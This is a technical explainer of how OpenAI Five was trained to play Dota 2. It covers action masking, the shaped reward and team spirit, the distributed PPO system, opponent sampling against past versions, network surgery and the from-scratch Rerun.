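When an action ignored one of the parts, OpenAI excluded that part from the update, because its gradient would have been pure noise. The choice of target also depended on the primary action. In the August 2018 diagram, the network picks the primary action first, then uses that action's embedding to adjust how it scores the possible targets, so it can favour different units for a healing spell than for an attack. OpenAI had included the delay so that heroes could time actions to the exact frame, but the policy never learned to do this, and acting at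 once worked better.

Before each decision, hand-written filters removed unavailable primary actions, such as casting a spell that was not ready or had no valid target nearby. In the games against OG, an average of 8.1 primary actions remained. Berner and colleagues say little about how such filters affect learning, but Huang and Ontañón (2020) analyze the effect in detail in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*.

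In Huang and Ontañón's example, four actions have equal scores, so each has a probability of 25%. If the third is impossible, the filter replaces its score with a huge negative number, and the other three each have a probability of one third. Suppose the policy picks the first action and receives a reward of 1. Without the filter, the gradient is 0.75 for the first action's score and −0.25 for each of the others, including the impossible one. With the filter, it is 0.67 for the first, −0.33 for the second and fourth, and zero for the third. Huang and Ontañón proved that this is the correct policy gradient for the filtered policy, so filtering is consistent with the theory behind PPO.

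They also measured the benefit of filtering out impossible actions by using PPO to train workers to gather resources in a small strategy game. On the largest map, a random choice picked a unit the player could control about once in 300 tries. With filtering, the agents averaged 40 points on every map size. The usual alternative is to leave impossible actions in and penalise them. With the best of four penalty settings, agents trained this way also averaged 40 on the smallest map, but on the larger maps no setting averaged more than 1 point. These agents rarely found the first reward, so they had almost nothing to learn from.

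OpenAI's filters probably mattered less than that, because on average about eight of at most 30 primary actions were available, and wandering at random in Dota brings some reward. The filters also didn't rule out invalid targets. If the network chose one for a valid action, nothing happened, so it had to learn suitable targets from experience.

OpenAI found that a single output for choosing target units learned to aim combat spells very well. Teleporting also needs a target unit, but players do it only occasionally, to cross the map. Updates from the far more common combat spells would have outweighed those from teleports, so OpenAI gave teleport targets a separate output.

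Something similar happened with wards. In an earlier version, one output determined both where a hero moved and where it placed a ward. Watching games in 2018, people at OpenAI noticed that heroes often dropped wards in the direction they were walking, and suspected that the output had specialised in movement. OpenAI fixed the problem by splitting the output into two copies, which started out identical and could then develop separately. More training might eventually have fixed it without this change.

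### What stayed scripted

Hand-written scripts controlled four parts of play throughout the project. The first improved heroes' spells, following a fixed schedule for each hero. The second kept heroes supplied with consumables, such as healing items, until a certain point in the game, and bought all other items in a fixed order. A hero can have six active items and up to three more in a backpack, and the third script kept roughly the most valuable six active. The fourth controlled the courier.

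The item and spell schedules came from the scripted bot OpenAI wrote at the start of the project. The paper's acknowledgements also credit Michael Cohen, known as Tortedelini, for guides and item builds. The network did influence one purchasing decision, the choice of who bought shared items such as wards. It predicted how each hero's wealth would rank within the team at the end of the game, and the script used that prediction to choose the buyer. Human teams usually give this job to their poorest players.

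In training, OpenAI varied the schedules so that the policy would learn to play against opponents who made different choices. The code randomly deleted some items from the item schedules and inserted others, sampled according to how often people bought them for that hero. These purchase frequencies were the only data from human games that the system used, but the item schedules, the scripts and the reward also drew on human knowledge.

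Hero selection was not a learned action either, and the policy trained on random line-ups. OpenAI used the network to estimate the team's chance of winning at the start of a game for each of the 4,900,896 possible line-ups from the 17 heroes. A search program then chose the hero that left the team best off if the opponents replied with their strongest picks. The network learned to estimate these chances through self-play, but drafting also relied on look-ahead search, which the policy did not use during a game.

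The scripts remained largely for historical reasons. OpenAI began by giving the network control of a few actions and added others over time. Each addition took engineering work, and the policy might quickly learn never to use the new action, and so fail to discover the few situations where it helped. OpenAI never completed its 2018 plan to remove the remaining scripts. Berner and colleagues say they saw no reason to continue once the system was superhuman, though they believe learned control could have made it even stronger.

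That belief is untested, and the remaining decisions may have been harder for PPO to learn than the ones it did. Item choices are infrequent, and their benefits are spread over many minutes. Human players also adapt their choices to what their opponents are doing, whereas OpenAI Five bought the same items for a given hero in every match. PPO learned to move, fight, choose targets, collect resources and decide when to attack or retreat. These skills make up most of the moment-to-moment game, but not all of its strategy.

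### The reward function

OpenAI wanted to maximise the chance of winning. To ease the credit assignment problem, it used a shaped reward, which also pays for intermediate achievements. Team members who knew the game set the weights at the start of the project and made only small adjustments afterwards:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Enemy ancient's health, from full to zero | 5 | Team |
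| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower, from the outermost tier to the innermost | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine (a healing building) | 2.25 | Team |
| Unlocking mega creeps (much stronger creeps) | 4 | Team |
| Taking the Aegis (an item that revives its holder) | 5 | Team |
| Losing the courier | −2 | Team |
| Dying | −1 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
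| Striking the final blow on a creep | −0.16 | Hero |
| Denying (finishing off a friendly creep to deprive the enemy) | 0.15 | Hero |
| Each point of experience | 0.002 | Hero |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | Hero |
| Each unit of gold spent without using the courier | 0.0006 | Hero |
| Change in health, from zero to full | 2 | Hero |
| Change in mana, from zero to full | 0.75 | Hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | Hero |

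Every hero receives the full amount of a team reward. Killing a hero or creep has a negative weight because the kill also brings gold and experience, which are rewarded separately. The negative weight keeps the total reward down, to about 0.4 for a creep.

The lane penalty applied only in training. OpenAI had noticed that its five heroes moved as a group and left the resources in the other lanes uncollected, so it randomly assigned each hero to certain lanes. The penalty for spending seven seconds in the wrong lane was slightly larger than the penalty for dying.

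The agent received two-thirds of the reward for a building as the building's health fell and the rest when it was destroyed, so an attack that damaged a tower without destroying it still earned something. Losing a given amount of health reduced the reward more when a hero had little left. Falling from full health to half reduced it by 0.56, and losing the other half reduced it by another 1.44, in addition to the penalty for dying.

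With these rewards, the agent largely didn't have to learn from wins and losses alone that gold, towers and staying alive are useful. The rewards also shortened the delay between an action and its reward, often to a few seconds. In a small experiment, an agent rewarded only for wins and losses still became competent, but much more slowly.

OpenAI adjusted the raw rewards in three ways. First, it made them zero-sum by subtracting the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's own. If one hero earns 0.4 for a creep, each enemy loses 0.08. A win gives each winning hero 5 and each losing hero −5. Without the subtraction, two copies of the policy could both have scored well by collecting gold instead of fighting. OpenAI wanted to rule this out because only one team can win a real game.

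The second adjustment reduced rewards as the game went on. The last part of a game, when heroes are strongest, produces far more gold, experience and kills than the first, and training would otherwise have focused on it. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

$$0.6^{\,T/10}$$

where *T* is the number of minutes since the start. A barracks is nominally worth 6 at the start, 2.16 after 20 minutes and 6 × 0.6⁴ = 0.78 after 40. A win is always worth 5. By minute 40, then, a barracks has gone from being worth more than a win to less than a sixth of one.

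The reward for gold fell in the same way. A hero needed about 830 gold at the start of the game to earn as much reward as from winning, and about 6,400 at minute 40. The adjustment shifted the reward from collecting resources toward winning as the game progressed. It also favoured speed, since destroying a tower ten minutes earlier earned two-thirds more reward. Berner and colleagues say that the shaped reward probably influenced OpenAI Five's style of play, though they don't single out this adjustment.

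### Team spirit

The third adjustment determined how far heroes shared their rewards. If hero *i* earned $\rho_i$ and the average over the team was $\bar\rho$, the hero received

$$r_i=(1-\tau)\,\rho_i+\tau\,\bar\rho$$

where τ is the team spirit, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose one hero gains 500 gold at the start of the game, worth 3 points, and its teammates gain nothing. The average is 0.6, and before the zero-sum subtraction the heroes receive:

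| Team spirit | Hero who gained the gold | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2.28 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The total is always 3, and only its distribution changes. Rewards that already go to the whole team, such as the 6 points for a barracks, are unaffected.

Team spirit matters most when an action lowers a hero's own reward but raises the team's total. Suppose a hero's death gives that hero a reward of −1 but lets a teammate earn 1.5. The team gains 0.5, or 0.1 per hero. Counting only these rewards, the hero who dies receives −1 at a team spirit of 0, −0.67 at 0.3 and +0.1 at 1. That hero's reward is positive only when team spirit is above about 0.91.

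A team spirit of 1 is therefore closest to what OpenAI wanted, but it makes learning noisier. A hero who makes a good move may receive a penalty because a teammate died on the other side of the map. OpenAI started OpenAI Five at 0.3, so that each hero got clearer feedback on its own fighting, and raised the setting to 1 over the course of training. This let the policy learn individual skills before it had to learn which hero was responsible for a shared result.

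### Where the reward and winning came apart

A shaped reward can change which policy is best. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping avoids this. It gives each situation a score, called its potential, and at every step adds to the reward the discounted potential of the new situation minus the potential of the old one. Over a whole game these additions cancel out except for a term that depends on the starting point, so they don't change which policy is best. OpenAI's health reward resembles this form, because a hero who loses health and then recovers it gets a net reward of about zero. The gold reward does not, because heroes keep the reward after spending or losing the gold. Berner and colleagues say they followed the idea only loosely and that its guarantee doesn't apply.

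An accident suggests that the difference mattered in practice. OpenAI had briefly let the network observe the team-spirit setting, and 128 parameters from that experiment remained in the network as a constant input. While debugging, a team member replaced them with zeros, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Random changes to the same parameters always made the agent worse. Berner and colleagues could not explain why zeros helped, but they believe training had missed the improvement because the shaped reward barely changed even though the agent won more often.

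## How self-play games became gradient updates

PPO needs a constant supply of recorded play from a policy close to the one it is updating. OpenAI built a distributed training system called Rapid to provide it. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes how OpenAI also used Rapid's implementation of PPO to train a robot hand to turn a block in its fingers. That training used 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs, and OpenAI Five used many times more of both.

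In June 2018, each of Rapid's workers ran a copy of the game together with the agent. OpenAI later moved the network onto separate machines. In the final system, rollout CPUs ran the games, forward-pass GPUs chose the actions, optimiser GPUs computed the updates, and a central store called the controller held the published parameters. Berner and colleagues give these figures for OpenAI Five and for Rerun, the second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch in 2019:

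| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout CPUs | 80,000–172,800 | 51,200 |
| Forward-pass GPUs | 500–1,440 | 512 |
| Optimiser GPUs | 480–1,536 | 512 |
| Time steps per batch | 983,040–3,145,728 | 983,040 |

The June 2018 system had 128,000 CPU cores and 256 GPUs, and OpenAI said it played 180 years of Dota a day. That equals about 66,000 games running nonstop at normal speed. If the games already ran at half speed, as they did later, about 131,000 ran at once, or roughly one per core. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* gives a figure of 900 years a day because it counts each of the five heroes separately.

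### Following 34 seconds of play

A stretch of 256 time steps from the middle of a training game covers 34 seconds of game time. At each time step, the rollout machine advances the game by four frames and collects everything the team can see. Collecting this through Valve's scripting interface was slow, so Valve helped OpenAI add a method that fetches the whole visible state at once. A small server attached to the game engine makes the result available over the network.

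A forward-pass GPU runs the network on this observation and samples an action from the resulting probabilities. It processes observations in batches of about 60, which is much more efficient than processing them one at a time. Meanwhile, the game runs for another four frames before receiving the action. Each hero therefore acts on information that is one time step old, but neither machine has to wait for the other.

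The games run at about half normal speed because OpenAI found that it could then run slightly more than twice as many in parallel, which increased the total amount of play. At this speed, the 34 seconds of game time take a little over a minute.

The rollout machine then sends the 256 time steps to an optimiser GPU and continues the same game. Splitting games into such short pieces has little effect on the advantage estimates, because GAE gives a prediction error 100 time steps later less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. Only the last few dozen steps of each piece lose much information, and for those the value function's final prediction estimates the return from the rest of the game.

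Each optimiser GPU has an experience buffer that holds 4,096 samples. Each sample is 16 consecutive time steps, so the 34 seconds of play become 16 samples. For each gradient step, the GPU draws 120 samples at random from its buffer. Samples from the same 34 seconds usually end up in different batches, and by chance some are drawn twice and others never.

Each optimiser GPU computes a gradient from its 120 samples. The GPUs then average their gradients and all apply the result, which keeps their copies of the network identical. In June 2018, when the network was much smaller, each step required synchronising 58 megabytes, and OpenAI overlapped most of the transfer with computation.

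After every 32 gradient steps, the optimisers publish a new version of the parameters to the controller. The forward-pass GPUs check the controller frequently and load the new version while their games are still in progress. This happens about once a minute, so dozens of versions each play part of a single game.

### The size of a batch

At OpenAI Five's largest scale, the arithmetic was

$$120\ \text{samples}\times16\ \text{time steps}\times1{,}536\ \text{GPUs}=2{,}949{,}120\ \text{time steps}$$

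The higher peak in the table comes from a period when each GPU used 128 samples. A batch of 2,949,120 time steps contains 109 hours of play. Five heroes each make a decision at every time step, so the batch contains 14.7 million decisions. The 34-second piece is 1/11,520 of the batch. Each version takes 32 batches, or about 146 days of game time.

In the earlier example of the hero and the nearly dead creep, single results vary by about 0.43 around the average advantage of 0.075, so it takes about 130 tries for the advantage to be twice the typical error in its estimate. A real game is much noisier. The batch also contains far fewer independent examples than its size suggests, because neighbouring time steps from one game are almost the same.

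Three standard techniques determine how this data changes the network:

- **Adam** divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, so parameters with very different gradients change at similar rates.
- **Gradient clipping** limits each parameter's gradient to five times its recent typical size, so that one unusual batch cannot change the network much.
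- **Truncated backpropagation through time** traces the effect of the LSTM's earlier states only as far back as the start of the 16-step sample, about two seconds, so the network gets no direct gradient for remembering something longer than that.

Gradient clipping is separate from PPO's clipping, which applies to probability ratios.

### Why the optimisers did not wait for games to end

Early in the project, rollout workers finished a whole game before sending any data. During a two-hour game, optimisers publishing one version a minute would publish about 120 versions and take about 3,840 gradient steps. Berner and colleagues write that gradients from such old data were "often useless or destructive".

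OpenAI made about seven million gradient steps in OpenAI Five's 180 days of training. Pausing the optimisers until the games ended would have kept the data on-policy, but it would have allowed only about 2,160 updates in that time.

OpenAI also compared its asynchronous system with a strictly on-policy one, in which the optimisers used only data from the current version, and each sample at most once. It measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating computed from the results of games. On its scale, random play scores 0, a hand-scripted bot scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scores 254. The asynchronous system reached 150 nearly three times as fast in wall-clock time, but the two systems improved at about the same rate per version.

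The gain therefore came from making more updates per hour, because each update improved the agent about as much as before. PPO could learn from slightly out-of-date data, although OpenAI's other experiments show that it tolerated much less staleness than the team had expected. The comparison used a single on-policy run, at about an eighth of Rerun's scale and early in training. A stronger agent might have benefited more from perfectly fresh data.

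### Choosing the opponent

The latest policy played itself in 80% of training games and a past version in the other 20%. OpenAI added every tenth version to the pool of past opponents. The run had passed 220,000 versions by April 2019, so the pool would have held about 22,000 opponents if OpenAI kept them all.

Most of these were far too weak to be useful, so OpenAI gave each past opponent *i* a quality score $q_i$. The chance of selecting it was

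$$p_i=\frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

This formula, called a softmax, makes an opponent about 2.7 times as likely to appear as another whose score is one point lower. A new opponent started with the highest score in the pool. If a past opponent won its game, its score stayed the same. If it lost, the score fell:

$$q_i\leftarrow q_i-\frac{\eta}{N\,p_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of opponents in the pool, and η is a constant that OpenAI set to 0.01.

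Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for how often each opponent plays. Suppose the pool has 100 opponents, and the current agent beats both A and B in 80% of games. A has a 4% chance of selection and B has 0.5%. Over 1,000 games against past opponents, ignoring the small changes in these chances along the way, the scores change as follows:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | 40 | 5 |
| Games lost | 32 | 4 |
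| Deduction per loss | 0.0025 | 0.02 |
| Total deduction | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Total if every loss cost 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

With a fixed deduction, A's score would fall eight times as fast as B's, although the two are equally hard to beat. With the division, the two chances cancel. If the current agent beats opponent *i* with probability $w_i$, the expected deduction per game is

$$p_i\times w_i\times\frac{\eta}{N\,p_i}=\frac{\eta\,w_i}{N}$$

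which depends only on how beatable the opponent is.

Statisticians call this importance weighting. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses it when a learner sees only the result of the option it picked, and shows that the estimates are right on average but noisier. OpenAI's rule has the same drawback. In a pool of 100, an opponent with a one-in-10,000 chance of selection would lose a full point after one defeat.

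Scores never rise, so an old opponent that becomes hard to beat again gets a larger share of games only as the scores of the others fall. The distribution still adapted over time. When the agent was improving quickly, recent versions got most of the games, and later many more of the older versions were still worth playing.

Games against past versions probably supplied less than 20% of the training data. A game produces on-policy data from both sides when the latest policy plays itself, but from only one side when it plays a past version. Berner and colleagues don't specify whether OpenAI discarded the past version's side, but if it did, these games supplied about a ninth of the data.

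### Strategy collapse

OpenAI included past versions of the agent as opponents to prevent what it called strategy collapse. An agent may need only a narrow set of strategies to beat its most recent version, and can then lose the ability to play against other opponents.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts out mixing all three moves, but its training opponent gradually comes to play scissors almost every time. The player can now win nearly every training game with rock, so it stops playing the other two moves. Despite these excellent results, anyone who plays paper will beat it every time.

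Adding a few old opponents would not fix this. Suppose 80% of games are against scissors and 20% are against an old version that plays paper, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Always playing rock earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per game, while always playing scissors earns 0.2, so rock is still the best choice. Old opponents are more likely to help in Dota, because the policy can see some of what the other team is doing and respond. It can learn to beat one style without giving up its answer to another, and occasional games against each style keep both skills in use.

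### What theory says about cycles

Strategy collapse is closely related to the cycles that can make self-play go round in circles. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that the results between agents in such a game always split into two parts:

$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)+c(v,w)$$

The left side is the margin by which agent *v* beats agent *w*. The function *f* gives each agent a rating, and the difference in ratings is the transitive part. The cyclic part, *c*, averages to zero over all of an agent's opponents, so an advantage against some means a disadvantage against others.

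For example, suppose agents A, B and C have ratings of 1, 0 and −1, and the cyclic part adds 3 points to A against B, to B against C and to C against A. Then A beats B by 4, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. Self-play that starts at C moves to B, then to A, and then back to C, the agent with the lowest rating. If the cyclic part were 1 instead of 3, A would beat both B and C, and self-play would stop at A.

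Self-play thus relies on the transitive part being large enough that an agent that beats its latest version also beats the earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on two games with strong cycles. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. When they judged self-play by its final agent, it did worst of four methods in both games. When they kept every agent it had produced, it slightly outperformed two of the other methods in Blotto. Self-play had found useful strategies in Blotto and then stopped using them, which is an argument for keeping old versions.

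According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges in two-player zero-sum games where both sides see everything, but it can cycle when information is hidden. Dota hides information from its players, so cycles are possible. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that ten minutes of Dota allow a cycle of at least 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ strategies, though the strategies in the proof are highly artificial. Each player uses its early moves to signal which strategy it is following, then wins or loses on purpose according to a table.

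Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that in games people enjoy, cycles, in which strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are most common at middling skill and become rare near the top. They found this pattern in several games, including Connect Four and StarCraft II, but did not test Dota 2. In their simulations, learning against a small population of past strategies cycled, while learning against a large enough population nearly always led to the strongest strategy. This could explain why OpenAI's large pool worked, but their proof of convergence doesn't cover it, because the proof requires each new strategy to beat every member of the population. OpenAI added new versions on a fixed schedule regardless of results.

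### Did the past opponents matter?

OpenAI had direct evidence for using past opponents before it built the five-player system. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated wrestlers with PPO and varied how far back their opponents could come from. Two of the researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, also set the research direction of the Dota project. They then had the resulting agents wrestle one another, with these average win rates:

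| Training opponents | Two-legged wrestler | Four-legged wrestler |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of versions | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

Training only against the latest version did worst for both the four-legged and two-legged wrestlers, but the best alternative differed. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because an untrained four-legged wrestler is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring, while an untrained two-legged one falls over within a few steps. OpenAI Five didn't need a hand-picked cut-off for old opponents, because its quality scores automatically phased out those that had become too easy.

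Many later systems also train against past versions of themselves. The football agents in *TiZero* (2023) began with the same 80/20 split, and DeepMind's AlphaStar also trained specialised opponents. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes forgetting how to beat past versions as a well-known problem with plain self-play.

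*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that plain self-play fails so generally. It compares methods designed to overcome that supposed failure with generic policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Over 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, the specialised methods did no better on exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could gain against the trained agent. Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only for games far smaller than Dota, so the result may not extend to OpenAI Five. OpenAI published no run without past opponents, so we don't know whether OpenAI Five would have reached the same level by playing only against its latest version.

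## The ten-month run, the repeat run and their cost

OpenAI trained its full-scale system to a superhuman level twice. The first run produced the agent that beat OG. The second, Rerun, began from random parameters in May 2019 to check that the result would repeat. OpenAI kept changing the network, the game and the settings during the first run, so it was not a controlled experiment. Its result reflects all of those changes together and gives little evidence about which ones mattered.

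### The main run

Berner and colleagues date the start of the run to 30 June 2018. In August 2018, however, OpenAI wrote that the agent contained parameters that had been training since 9 June, through six major revisions. OpenAI may have carried parameters over from an earlier run, though the paper doesn't mention one. Its log of changes includes these entries:

| Date | Version | Parameters (millions) | Versions per day since previous row | Change |
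|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2018 | 1 | 43.4 | – | Start |
| 17 August | 81,821 | 43.6 | 1,705 | Dota 2 version 7.19 |
| 26 August | 91,471 | 156.7 | 1,072 | Doubled LSTM |
| 27 September | 123,821 | 156.8 | 1,011 | More heroes |
| 20 December | 203,241 | 157.7 | 945 | Dota 2 version 7.20 |
| 23 January 2019 | 211,191 | 158.5 | 234 | Better information about spell effects |
| 5 April | 220,076 | 158.5 | 123 | Dota 2 version 7.21 |

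Almost all of the network's growth came on 26 August, when OpenAI increased the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units. Most of the other changes in the log gave the agent new information, such as the time until neutral creatures would appear, or let it use another item.

The number of versions per day fell sharply after December. Rerun, which used a network of the same size, produced about 1,300 versions a day. At that pace, the 8,885 versions between 23 January and 5 April amount to about a week of training, spread over ten weeks. The whole run included 180 days of training over almost 300 days of real time. Berner and colleagues attribute the difference to restarts and reverts. In a revert, OpenAI went back to an earlier version and discarded the training since then.

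An attempt to add heroes may account for some of the missing weeks. OpenAI wrote in April 2019 that it had spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. The agent reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the new heroes and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG. OpenAI played that match with 17 heroes and had not investigated why the agent learned so slowly with the larger pool.

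The agent's TrueSkill rating rose quickly to about 200 and then more slowly to 254 by the match against OG. Berner and colleagues think the early rise was fast partly because of how the rating scale works. A lead of 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate anywhere on the scale, and it is easier to find ways of consistently beating a weak agent than a strong one.

The curve also exaggerates the later progress. OpenAI computed all the ratings on the final version of the game, so the older agents faced rules, items and actions they had never met in training. The curve bends around December 2018, when OpenAI moved to version 7.20 and gave the network control of a new action, and Berner and colleagues believe this mismatch contributed to the bend. The final agent was almost certainly much stronger than the version that lost at The International in August 2018, since it won 99.9% of its games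 against that version. It is harder to tell how much of the rise in its rating came from better play and how much from familiarity with the new rules.

### Tuning by hand

OpenAI could not afford a separate full-scale run to test each setting, so it experimented on the main one. When progress levelled off, the team changed a setting, then kept the change or reverted it. Over the ten months, it lengthened the planning horizon from 60 to 840 seconds and varied the learning rate, which scales each update, between 0.00005 and 0.000001. Berner and colleagues do not claim that the settings were optimal.

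This approach worked worst just before The International. The team suspected that its agent was not yet as good as the best human players, and in the last few days it tried risky changes in the hope of a sudden improvement. It repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand. It had also just moved to a new version of the game, on 17 August, and a day later it removed some observations described in the log only as "cheating".

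On 18 August, four days before the first match, OpenAI also changed the couriers. Until then each hero had its own invulnerable courier, and constant deliveries of healing items let the heroes attack almost without a break. The new rules gave each team a single courier that could die. OpenAI said afterwards that it did not think this change had caused its two defeats, but with so many changes in one week it could not separate their effects. The team later called this kind of frantic search "designing skyscrapers", and Berner and colleagues conclude that automated systems should choose such settings in future.

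### How surgery worked

Adding even one observation changes the shape of a network, so the old parameters no longer fit. OpenAI's usual practice had been to train each major revision from scratch. For OpenAI Five it developed surgery, a set of tools for copying the old parameters into the new network so that the agent plays exactly as before. If *E* is the code that turns a game state *s* into the network's input, and hats mark the new versions, the goal is

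$$\hat\pi\big(\hat E(s)\big)=\pi\big(E(s)\big)\quad\text{for every } s$$

Suppose a small part of the network receives two inputs, 1 and 2, and passes them through two units to one output. Leaving out the constant terms and nonlinearities, the weights are

$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0.5&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{bmatrix}2&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

The units produce 1 and 2.5, and the output is 2 × 1 − 2.5 = −0.5. OpenAI now wants to add a third input, which currently has the value 4, and a third unit. The new weights are

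$$\hat W_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.3&-0.7&0.2\end{bmatrix},\qquad \hat W_2=\begin{bmatrix}2&-1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The last column of $\hat W_1$ is zero, so the new input doesn't affect the old units, which still produce 1 and 2.5. The bottom row of $\hat W_1$ contains random weights, with which the new unit produces 0.3 − 1.4 + 0.8 = −0.3. The last entry of $\hat W_2$ is zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the output, which is still −0.5.

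The network can still learn with these zeros. The gradient for a weight is the error signal at its output multiplied by the value at its input. That value is 4 for the new input's weights and −0.3 for the new unit's outgoing weight, so all of them can move away from zero at the first update. If the new unit's incoming weights were also zero, it would produce 0, and neither its incoming nor its outgoing weights would ever change. Random incoming weights prevent this and make new units differ from one another. Random outgoing weights would send noise into the rest of the network. The agent would then play badly, and the resulting large gradients could destroy what it had learned.

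After a surgery, Adam's running averages of past gradients no longer matched the new network, so OpenAI set the learning rate to zero for several hours while the averages adjusted. OpenAI also had to perform the same surgery on every past opponent in the self-play pool. An inexact conversion would have weakened those opponents permanently.

The tools could not easily remove anything. When OpenAI stopped using an observation, the input stayed in the network with a constant value. One observation appears twice because OpenAI first encoded it as a plain number, later added a proper categorical version, and could not delete the original.

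Deciding which parameters to copy took a good deal of manual work. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) set out to automate it in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*. Their program passes labels through the network in place of numbers. Each parameter collects the labels of the inputs that reach it, and comparing the old and new networks then shows which parameters have moved and which are new. In a test that added 12 observations per hero to the network that played OG, the program transferred 98.68% of the parameters in about 38 seconds. The test measured how many parameters the program could copy, but not how well the agent played or learned afterwards. Raiman and colleagues leave open how to continue training after surgery "without scrambling transferred weights".

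### Enlarging the LSTM and adding actions

Doubling the LSTM was the largest surgery of the run and could not use this scheme. Because an LSTM's state feeds back into it, the outgoing weights of one new unit are also the incoming weights of others. According to Berner and colleagues, setting these weights to random values would have disturbed the agent's play, and setting them to zero would have made the new units identical in a way that training could never undo.

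OpenAI compromised by initializing the new weights with random values much smaller than the existing weights, at the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agent's rating. About 113 million parameters, or 72% of the enlarged network, were initialized this way. An exact solution seems possible in a standard LSTM, with random weights from the old units to the new ones and zero weights from the new units to the old ones and to the output layers. Berner and colleagues don't discuss this option, so it is unclear whether something in their version of the LSTM ruled it out.

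Changes to the game itself raised a different problem, because no choice of parameters can guarantee that a policy trained under the old rules will play well under the new ones. When Dota 2 was updated, OpenAI usually just switched the training games to the new version, and the agent adapted. OpenAI switched to version 7.21d only eight days before the agent played OG.

OpenAI had to take more care when adding new actions. In December 2018 it gave the network control of buyback, which lets a dead hero pay gold to return to the game immediately. The network was at first worse at this than the script it replaced. When OpenAI handed over control in every game at once, the agent began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both teams wasted their buybacks, and its skill dropped. It might have recovered, but only by using a lot of computing power to relearn what it already knew. OpenAI therefore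 gradually raised the share of training games in which the network controlled buyback from 0% to 100%. If the agent's rating fell, OpenAI went back and tried again more slowly.

### Repeating the run from scratch

Rerun trained from the start on the final code, network and game. Berner and colleagues give 18 May 2019 as its first day but two different dates for its last. The main text has 12 June, 25 days later, and an appendix has 12 July, 55 days later. Only the July date fits the two months that they say the run took, or their schedule, which includes a change on day 42:

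| Day | Version | TrueSkill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Start: team spirit 0.3, horizon 180 seconds, entropy weight 0.01, learning rate 0.00005 |
| 13 | 15,000 | 210 | Team spirit to 0.8 |
| 20 | 23,000 | 232 | Horizon to 360 seconds |
| 33 | 43,000 | 245 | Entropy weight to 0.001 |
| 42 | 54,000 | 258 | Learning rate to 0.000005 |

OpenAI made each change gradually, over a day or two. After six weeks, Rerun's rating had already passed 254, the rating of the agent that beat OG. By the end, Rerun was winning more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It had used 150 petaflop/s-days of optimisation compute, about a fifth of OpenAI Five's 770. OpenAI then stopped training, although the rating was still rising and the schedule included further changes.

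Rerun succeeded from new random parameters, which is strong evidence that the original success didn't depend on a lucky starting point or on the particular history of hand-tuning and surgery. However, the same team ran it using its own code, and one repeat isn't enough to estimate how often the recipe would fail. Berner and colleagues also report no matches between Rerun and professional players, so the evidence that Rerun is better than OpenAI Five comes from games between the two agents.

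Rerun also gives a rough estimate of the time surgery saved. If OpenAI had spent two months retraining after each of about 20 major changes, the project would have taken 40 months instead of 10. Berner and colleagues call this comparison naive, because in practice they would have made fewer changes. They also see little need for surgery when the final environment is available from the start. It wasn't available in this project, because OpenAI learned much of what went into Rerun's code and settings from the first run.

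### Why the first agent levelled off

Berner and colleagues write that their agent trained with surgery levelled off at a lower skill than the one trained from scratch. The difference is unlikely to be chance, because identical runs in OpenAI's small experiments differed by only about 2 rating points, while the from-scratch agent's 98% win rate against the other implies a gap of well over 8.

One possible cause is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn after long training. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses skills it once had. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it with PPO in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk and changed the floor's friction every 2 million time steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse with each new level of friction.

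In another test, they kept the friction constant. PPO improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the robot failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive, and its weights had kept growing. PPO held up much better when the researchers penalised large weights and continually reset a small fraction of little-used units to random values.

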